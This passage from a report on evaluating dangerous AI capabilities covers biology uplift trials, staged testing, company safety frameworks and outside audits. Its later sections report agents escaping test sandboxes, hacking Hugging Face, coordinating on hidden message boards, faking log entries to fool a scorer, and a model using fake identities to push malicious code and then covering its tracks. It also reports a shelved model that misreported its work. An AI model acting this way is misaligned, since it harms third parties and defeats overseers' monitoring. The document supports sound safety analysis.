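METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, so METR decided to change the design.

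Biology trials may run into this problem too. Four members of Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. As people rely more on AI, it will be harder to recruit a comparison group that works without it.

### Experts and well-funded groups

Some biosecurity researchers think novices are the wrong people to study. A novice needs help with almost everything, while an expert may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. On this view, AI will make experts dangerous first, and a trial that finds little benefit for novices is falsely reassuring.

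Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument by showing that the group AI helps more need not be the group that adds more danger. If N people or groups attempt an attack, each with probability p of succeeding without AI, and AI multiplies that probability by u, the expected number of additional successes is N × p × (u − 1). Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, and AI multiplies it by four. That adds 0.03 expected successful attacks. If five expert groups each have a 2% chance, and AI multiplies it by 1.5, that adds 0.05. These numbers are invented, and the order could reverse with more novices or fewer malicious experts.

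Forecasters also expect danger to grow more slowly than uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The evidence on experts comes mostly from Anthropic, and mostly from planning exercises. In June 2026, the company tested Claude Mythos 5 with six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using AI. The teams worked on designing a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as a harmful one. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists.

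Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team. Anthropic concluded that access to the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called this its strongest single sign of danger at the higher threshold. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but the teams did it in 16 hours.

The result is less certain than it sounds. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two of six places by chance about one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the time saved is the graders' guess, not a measurement.

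Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Together the exercises make it plausible that AI lets a well-trained biologist do much of a specialist's planning. But both were small, and neither involved laboratory work.

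Mythos 5 did less well in a trial closer to the real danger. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an expert in using AI, tried to plan a biological catastrophe. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic still judged that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success.

Skilled users may gain more partly because they waste less time on the model's errors. Anthropic reported that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. Experts also gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 study, though neither gain was conclusive. If this pattern holds in laboratory work, Active Site's result is a poor guide to what a trained biologist could do with the same models. Measuring that would take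 a laboratory trial with experts, who are harder to recruit than students and more expensive to employ for eight weeks.

### Too slow for an early warning

Uplift trials are most useful for correcting false alarms. Active Site's trial showed that the practical benefit of a chatbot was probably much smaller than o3's quiz scores suggested. From those scores alone, a government might have concluded in early 2025 that any student with a chatbot had the help of a leading virologist. A large enough trial can also put an upper limit on how much a model helps, which a benchmark cannot do. But the limit applies to the average participant, and an attack requires only one unusually capable or persistent person.

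Readers may also miss a real danger if they take a trial's "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". Active Site would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. The trial already took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, whereas a company can run a quiz on a new model in a day.

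Results therefore tend to come late. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. GPT-5 was released when participants had finished about 28 of their 39 sessions, so they did most of their work with older models. At the pace METR now measures in software, models' time horizon doubles more than twice in eight months. Models may improve at a different rate in biology, but Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that their laboratory advice also improved considerably.

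Anthropic now sometimes skips uplift trials for models that are no more capable than its best earlier ones, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable if other tests can identify those models, but many of the automated tests no longer help because models already exceed the levels Anthropic considers notable. MCNAIR, an outside group, points out in a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision that most of Anthropic's judgement about the higher threshold depends on work with human experts and non-experts.

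Researchers can get an answer sooner by scoring intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did. More people reach these steps than finish the whole task, so a smaller trial can detect a difference. Researchers can also recruit and train participants, prepare the laboratory and agree on the scoring before a new model exists. The trial itself would still take weeks, so a company that wanted the result before release would have to start it on an unfinished version of the model.

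## Testing in stages during development, and what companies do with the results

A company trains a model over weeks or months and can start testing it before it is finished. At each stage, the company can learn something different and has different options if the results are bad.

| Stage | What the company can learn | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A forecast from earlier and smaller models | Whether to train the model, how large to make it and how well to guard it |
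| During training | The scores of checkpoints | The training method, the pace and the security |
| Before internal use | The abilities and behaviour of a nearly finished model | Which staff and AI agents may use it, and for what |
| Before release | The results of expert tests, trials and outside testing | The safeguards, the range of users, or the release itself |
| After release | What the model can do with newer tools | The safeguards and access, unless the company has published the weights |

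### From forecast to release

Before training there is no model to test, so a company has to rely on a forecast. It can at least use the forecast to decide how much security the training run needs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants these documents to eventually become full safety cases, but acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as the safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants.

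Once training begins, the company can test checkpoints. A checkpoint may look weaker than the finished model because developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. Testers can partly correct for this by giving the checkpoint some of that training before testing it. Even late checkpoints can differ, as AISI found when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the first version could not.

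Tests before internal use are most useful if they resemble the work that staff will give the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them on the public site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole work sessions and then restored limited access.

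Just before release, a company can run its slowest tests and bring in outside testers. After release, it has to repeat some of the tests, since new tools and larger token budgets can reveal abilities that the first testers did not see. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses this with a report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models.

### Dangers that come before release

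A test just before release can protect the public from misuse by customers, but by then the model may have existed for months. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes three risks during that time. Someone could steal the model and use it without the company's safeguards. A model that does research for the company could falsify safety experiments or insert bugs into code. AI could also speed up the company's research so much that governments would not notice a new danger in time to respond.

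Clymer and colleagues wrote that, as of April 2025, the US and UK institutes that test AI models did so only before external release and had no way to track the models companies used internally. They recommended that companies promptly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from internal models.

They also estimated that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If that is right, even tests at the start of training come too late to begin preparing them. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, two years is almost seven doublings, so a warning level would have to be set at about a hundredth of the danger threshold. Companies would have to start building these safeguards based on a forecast, long before any test results were alarming.

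OpenAI's Astra shows how earlier testing can help. OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and published its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September. If it had tested only at the end, Astra would have run under the weaker controls for those four weeks. OpenAI has since also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

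Unreleased models often have fewer protections than public ones. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, as saying that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test where its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

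Testers have good reason to switch some safeguards off, because a model that refuses to hack will score low on a hacking test regardless of its ability. But then only monitoring and the isolation of the test computers keep a capable model from reaching the internet. A company therefore needs strong containment before it tests for hacking, not just after a test shows that the model is dangerous.

### A cheap test that triggers an expensive one

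Experts cannot spend weeks examining every checkpoint, so a company can test in two steps. First, a quick, automated screening test checks whether a model has reached a warning level. If it has, experts examine the model more closely to find out whether it has reached the danger threshold.

OpenAI uses this design. It sets threshold scores for its automated tests in advance, and a model that reaches one may get a "deep dive", which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. Google's alert thresholds have a similar purpose.

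The chance of finding a dangerous model is the chance that the screening test flags it multiplied by the chance that the experts then recognise the danger. Suppose a company makes 40 model versions in a year, four of them dangerous, and its experts recognise 95% of the dangerous models they examine. The table compares three cut-off scores for sending a model to the experts. The figures are invented.

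| Trigger score | Dangerous versions flagged | Harmless versions flagged | Expert examinations | Dangerous versions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 5 | 67% |
| Medium | 90% | 20% | 11 | 86% |
| Low | 99% | 50% | 22 | 94% |

With the high trigger score, perfect experts would raise the share of dangerous models found only from 67% to 70%, because they never examine the other 30%. The company would do better to lower the trigger score and pay for more examinations. A dangerous model that the screening test misses is also hard to notice afterwards, because the company has recorded it as needing no expert examination and nobody has any reason to look again.

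Repeating the screening test helps only if the test misses dangerous models for different reasons each time. A company that gives models poor tools or too few tokens will make the same mistake with every checkpoint. It can check for this by sending the experts a few randomly chosen models that passed the screening test. If the experts find a dangerous one, the company knows its screening test is failing.

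The company also has to decide when to test. The early safety frameworks relied heavily on effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after a fourfold increase, and at least every three months. OpenAI's threshold was a twofold increase, and Google's in 2024 was sixfold. Anthropic now uses ninefold growth per year as an example of ordinary progress. At that rate, a company would test about every four months with a twofold trigger, every eight months with a fourfold one and every ten months with a sixfold one.

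Such a trigger adjusts automatically if training speeds up. But it can miss improvements that take little computing power, such as the tools that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in Project Naptime.

Testing at fixed intervals catches gains from any source, but the right interval depends on the pace of progress. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, a company has to test about twice as often to keep the amount of progress between tests the same.

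A jump in scores is more direct evidence of what the company wants to know, but it appears only on tests that can still distinguish between models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all the Cybench puzzles, so a company waiting for a jump on that benchmark would have seen none. The safest rule is to test when any of the three triggers occurs, because they tend to fail for different reasons.

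### Three safety frameworks

In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause development or release if those safeguards are not in place. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now follow this pattern to different degrees.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
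|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | 2026 |
| Danger thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI, one for automated research | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels |
| When it assesses models | Every 3 to 6 months, and when a model is significantly more capable | New frontier models and significant changes | Regularly, and more often if progress speeds up |
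| Margin below the threshold | No fixed margin | Trigger scores on automated tests | Alert thresholds with a safety buffer |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself, and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | A response plan and a review of the safeguards |

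Google's framework comes closest to a true early warning, because it has a separate level meant to leave time before the next assessment. OpenAI's High level can likewise give early warning of Critical, if models spend long enough between the two. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the two levels. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it might be sensible to add earlier, more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

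Anthropic's list of thresholds still has no entry for hacking, three months after the company restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Under the company's policy, if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis. Staff can use the model in the meantime.

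Anthropic made the largest change to its framework in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

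The rewrite also added two requirements, the regular risk reports and a set of public safety goals that the company grades itself on. Anthropic (2026) presented them as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the greater openness but noted that it still depends largely on self-reporting. GovAI preferred honesty about the company's constraints to promises it would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

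OpenAI's 2025 revision also strengthened some parts of its framework and weakened others. OpenAI reduced its levels of risk to two and tied each to specific safeguards, but it removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. It also said it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One critic concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

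That gap mattered sixteen months later, when OpenAI found that Astra might be at the Critical level. Over the following days and weeks, it worked out much of its response one workload at a time, then announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

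A framework also needs staff to carry it out. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

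Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies can copy what other industries do, such as appointing an executive responsible for risk, for which the median score was zero. In risk analysis, even a company that copied the best of its peers would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet has good methods.

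Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the largest risk it would accept and turn it into pairs of measurable indicators. In each pair, one indicator measures how dangerous the model is, the other measures how well the safeguards work, and a rule links the two. For example, a company might promise that once a model completes a certain cyber range in three of ten attempts, its safeguards will block 99% of the attacks that a hired team devises. Outsiders could then check whether the company had kept its promise.

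Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide whether to take important steps such as pausing development. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks outside the familiar categories.

These grades cover only what companies have written, and a company's testing may be better or worse than its framework suggests. The criteria also come from a risk management proposal by some of the researchers who did the grading, so companies lost marks for taking a different approach. And the grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which probably made its framework stronger on transparency and weaker on firm commitments. The finding about measurable indicators is less open to these objections, because readers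 can check whether a threshold contains a number or a clear test.

### What has made companies act

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse than its earlier models had. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any previous model crossed the danger threshold, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4, although it had not found that the model did cross it. The evidence included better results on biology tests and the planning trial in which people with Opus 4 did far better than people with only the internet.

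If Anthropic had required proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, the same results would probably not have led it to add protections. It could act on a doubt partly because it could still release the model with the protections in place. These protections, which Anthropic still uses, include classifiers that block dangerous conversations, exemptions for trusted users, and security against theft. Active Site's laboratory trial later that year found little practical benefit for novices, so Anthropic may have acted before its models reached the threshold, as an early warning is supposed to allow.

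On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

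The evidence came from tests of the model's behaviour. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Jain did not name the evaluations. The model did not always report accurately what it had done.

OpenAI's capability thresholds would not have stopped the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had already released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking. Experts testing that model had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and rated it Critical for hacking and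 High for AI self-improvement. Under its framework, OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it adds stronger safeguards. A model's own bad behaviour is harder to guard against from outside, particularly if the model also gives misleading accounts of its work.

The other major decisions of 2025 and 2026 had different kinds of evidence behind them.

| Decision | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic strengthens safeguards for Opus 4, May 2025 | Biology tests and a planning trial that could not rule out danger |
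| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Flaws and exploits that the model produced in real software |
| OpenAI pauses some training and work with Astra, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face incident, hacking tests and expert assessments |
| OpenAI pauses training with external tools, September 2026 | Another escape from a test environment |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on tests of deception and staying within a task |

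None of these decisions rested on a public benchmark score alone. Benchmarks probably helped the companies decide what to investigate, but they acted only after more specific tests or after something had gone wrong. Outsiders cannot tell how often a company saw similar evidence and did nothing, because companies rarely publish decisions to carry on as before.

### Outside testers

Outside testers can look for mistakes that a company has missed or would prefer not to find, but their access depends on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers who see confidential information usually do so under individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public. The company can influence when the tests take place, what they cover and what the testers publish.

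SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a timetable for one such test. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio therefore had 18 days for its work, and OpenAI had four days to consider the final report before release.

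SecureBio had unusually good access, including to a version with no biological safeguards. It found that an early version with the outer layer of safeguards turned off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so users were probably never exposed to the problem, but anyone who bypassed the outer layer would have faced one less layer of protection.

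Eighteen days is enough to run benchmarks and find a gap of this kind, but far too short for a laboratory trial with people or a long search for abilities that the usual prompts and tools do not bring out. Some outside results also appear only after release. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the GPT-6 Astra system card was published, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The system card included some of the institute's earlier test results.

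Brundage and colleagues propose audits of whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues suggest the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

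Anthropic's policy provides for limited outside review. The company must arrange a full review if a model passes its threshold for automated research and the published report leaves out information that an outside expert would need. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review of all or part of a report, though that review may be private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, send it to the board and the trust, and share it with reviewers within a week. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews earlier.

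### Fixed rules or judgement

One of the two main reasons companies give for keeping judgement in the process is that they cannot say in advance which tests will matter. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its long-running model, which failed in ways that no existing test covered. If Anthropic had tied a rule to Cybench, that rule would have been useless by the time of Mythos Preview.

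The other reason is competition. A company that binds itself to pause may fall behind and then lose its influence over how others develop AI. This argument has some force, but any company can use it to justify continuing, including one that overestimates how careful it is. As a partial check, Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on the risks other companies are taking anyway.

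Critics answer that the companies making these judgements gain too much from carrying on. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that no private company should make such a decision alone. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic over the delay, and trailing companies have even more reason to release quickly. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

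Commercial pressure sometimes works against release. Jackson also notes that investors seemed to react badly to news about safety problems, and an AI agent that misreports its work is a poor product. A company may therefore have reason to fix deception that its customers would notice, but it has much less reason to delay a reliable model that would help a few of them build a weapon.

There is some evidence both for fixed rules and for leaving decisions to companies' judgement. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its framework did not require it to, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour that its capability thresholds did not cover. But judgement also allowed companies to drop or soften commitments as these became harder to keep, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies sometimes did so without a clear justification.

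A company could combine the two by fixing a minimum response in advance and using judgement only to go beyond it. It would state which result triggers an expert examination, how soon the examination must happen, and which activities stop until it is complete. It could replace a saturated test as long as it published the change and its reasons before testing the next model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a rule for hacking. Anthropic has no hacking threshold, and OpenAI's Critical level refers to exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without specifying how many.

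## What watching AI systems in use reveals

A company can write a rule only for a result it expects, but in 2026 some of the clearest signs of danger were things nobody had written a test for. People found them by watching what AI systems did, or by noticing the damage. Observation covers far more behaviour than any set of tasks, because staff, customers and attackers try things that testers never think of. It also shows what models tend to do, not just what they can do. The main drawback is that nobody can see an ability in use until a model has it, and by then someone may already have suffered harm.

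What people observe in use can still give early warning of something worse. A break-in that does little damage may come before one that does a lot, and a method that works only with one company's newest model may soon work with others. AI companies are the first to see how a model is used, first by their own staff and then by their customers, while everyone else mostly sees the effects.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

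In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. Each agent (a copy of a model working on one task with software tools) was supposed to be in its own isolated environment with no internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, and they used flaws in that store to get onto the internet.

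In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI reconstructs what the agents did next. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secret information when they processed it. Agents then ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

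Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attack was flagged by a detection system that uses language models to sort real threats from routine alerts. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, not yet knowing that its agents were responsible for the attack. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in there. By the time OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the attack had been over for a week.

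It had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Time before the break-in | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and using the internet without permission | 6½ weeks | The agents carried on |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym test | 2 weeks | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
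| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | 6 days | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flaw and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

The incident response leaders did not realise at the time that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered. On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages, by putting them in folder names. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to an earlier response. Its monitoring produced warnings earlier than many benchmarks would have, but the people who received them did not treat them as warnings of an attack on another company.

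OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

### What the outside investigators found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

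The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little of their budget left, persuading them to run experiments that would help the group but would probably make them fail their own tasks.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden text that a successful attack would retrieve. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

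Monitoring depends on accurate records, and some of the agents had begun to interfere with theirs. At least 20% of the agents in Wijk and colleagues' collection showed a clear interest in tampering. About 7% faked some entries, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. Every faked entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out subtler fakes.

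The investigators also could not read everything themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not be sure that the model was honest about agents like itself. Their count of messages is fairly reliable because they checked samples against the original records, but their account of the agents' motives rests partly on summaries that nobody could fully verify.

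### Whether any test had pointed to it

Hacking benchmarks had already shown that the newest models could find and exploit flaws, the skill that ExploitGym measured. But no benchmark had measured whether hundreds of agents would combine their efforts, or attack a company unrelated to their task. OpenAI did not write a test of models' tendency to attack outside systems until after the incident. In preliminary results, that tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software that customers use. The incident is therefore better evidence about the risks inside AI companies than about those from ordinary customers.

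The most relevant earlier clues came from watching models at work. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate escape a day before, in which a pre-release model left its isolated environment to post on GitHub. An early version of Mythos Preview had also escaped when a simulated user told it to try. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic reported with that model involved earlier internal versions. An outside tester who saw only the finished model would probably have missed them.

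When OpenAI went back through its training records, it also found that the research model had probed its surroundings more and more often during one training run, especially when the tools it was supposed to use did not work. Training sometimes rewarded this. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. A steady rise in the rate of probing during training could serve as a warning. OpenAI had the data to calculate that rate before July but had not yet looked for this behaviour.

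### A hacking test that reached real people

AISI was similarly surprised in late July, while testing seven models on two cyber ranges with the developers' hacking safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

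In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI added that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

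AISI found out on 28 July, when its security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had gone undetected since 25 July because AISI had no system to monitor tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring caught the agent partly by luck, since the agent used Tor only to get around GitHub's restrictions.

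The incident could have been a false alarm about the model's character. Some faulty instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI had also not told it to leave real people alone, and an agent in a simulated network might reasonably assume that everyone it meets is simulated too.

AISI examined these explanations by replaying the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often did conclude that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often (AISI, 2026). Confusion about the setting therefore does little to excuse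 the attacks. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays but also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the drop in attacks. More replays may not settle the question, because a model that recognises tests can also recognise a replay.

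### Searching old records

The summer's incidents led other organisations to look back through their own tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some records. In August, the company found a fourth case in them, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four cases, Anthropic's testing partner had connected the model to the internet by mistake, while telling it that it was in a simulation without internet access.

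Nobody noticed the January case for about seven months. At the current pace, models' time horizon doubles almost twice in that time. If Anthropic had found and announced the case immediately, other companies would have known almost half a year before the Hugging Face attack that a hacking test could reach real systems.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and judged only the same four incidents to be serious. People could not read that many flagged records, so a company that wants to catch such events quickly has to let AI models do most of the reviewing. The doubts that Wijk and colleagues had about the models' reliability apply here too.

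iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its own old records. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). So several organisations had the same blind spot at once, because they did not watch their hacking tests closely enough. An outside review in 2026 also found gaps in one company's internal monitoring.

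### Signs that research is speeding up

Companies can also observe how much AI contributes to their own research, which can warn of faster progress before any new dangerous ability appears. Anthropic has published the most figures. The first two below come from its securities filing, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), and the third comes from Anthropic's post that month on measuring the pace of AI development. The last is METR's estimate, given earlier, of how much Anthropic's progress in capabilities has sped up.

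| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
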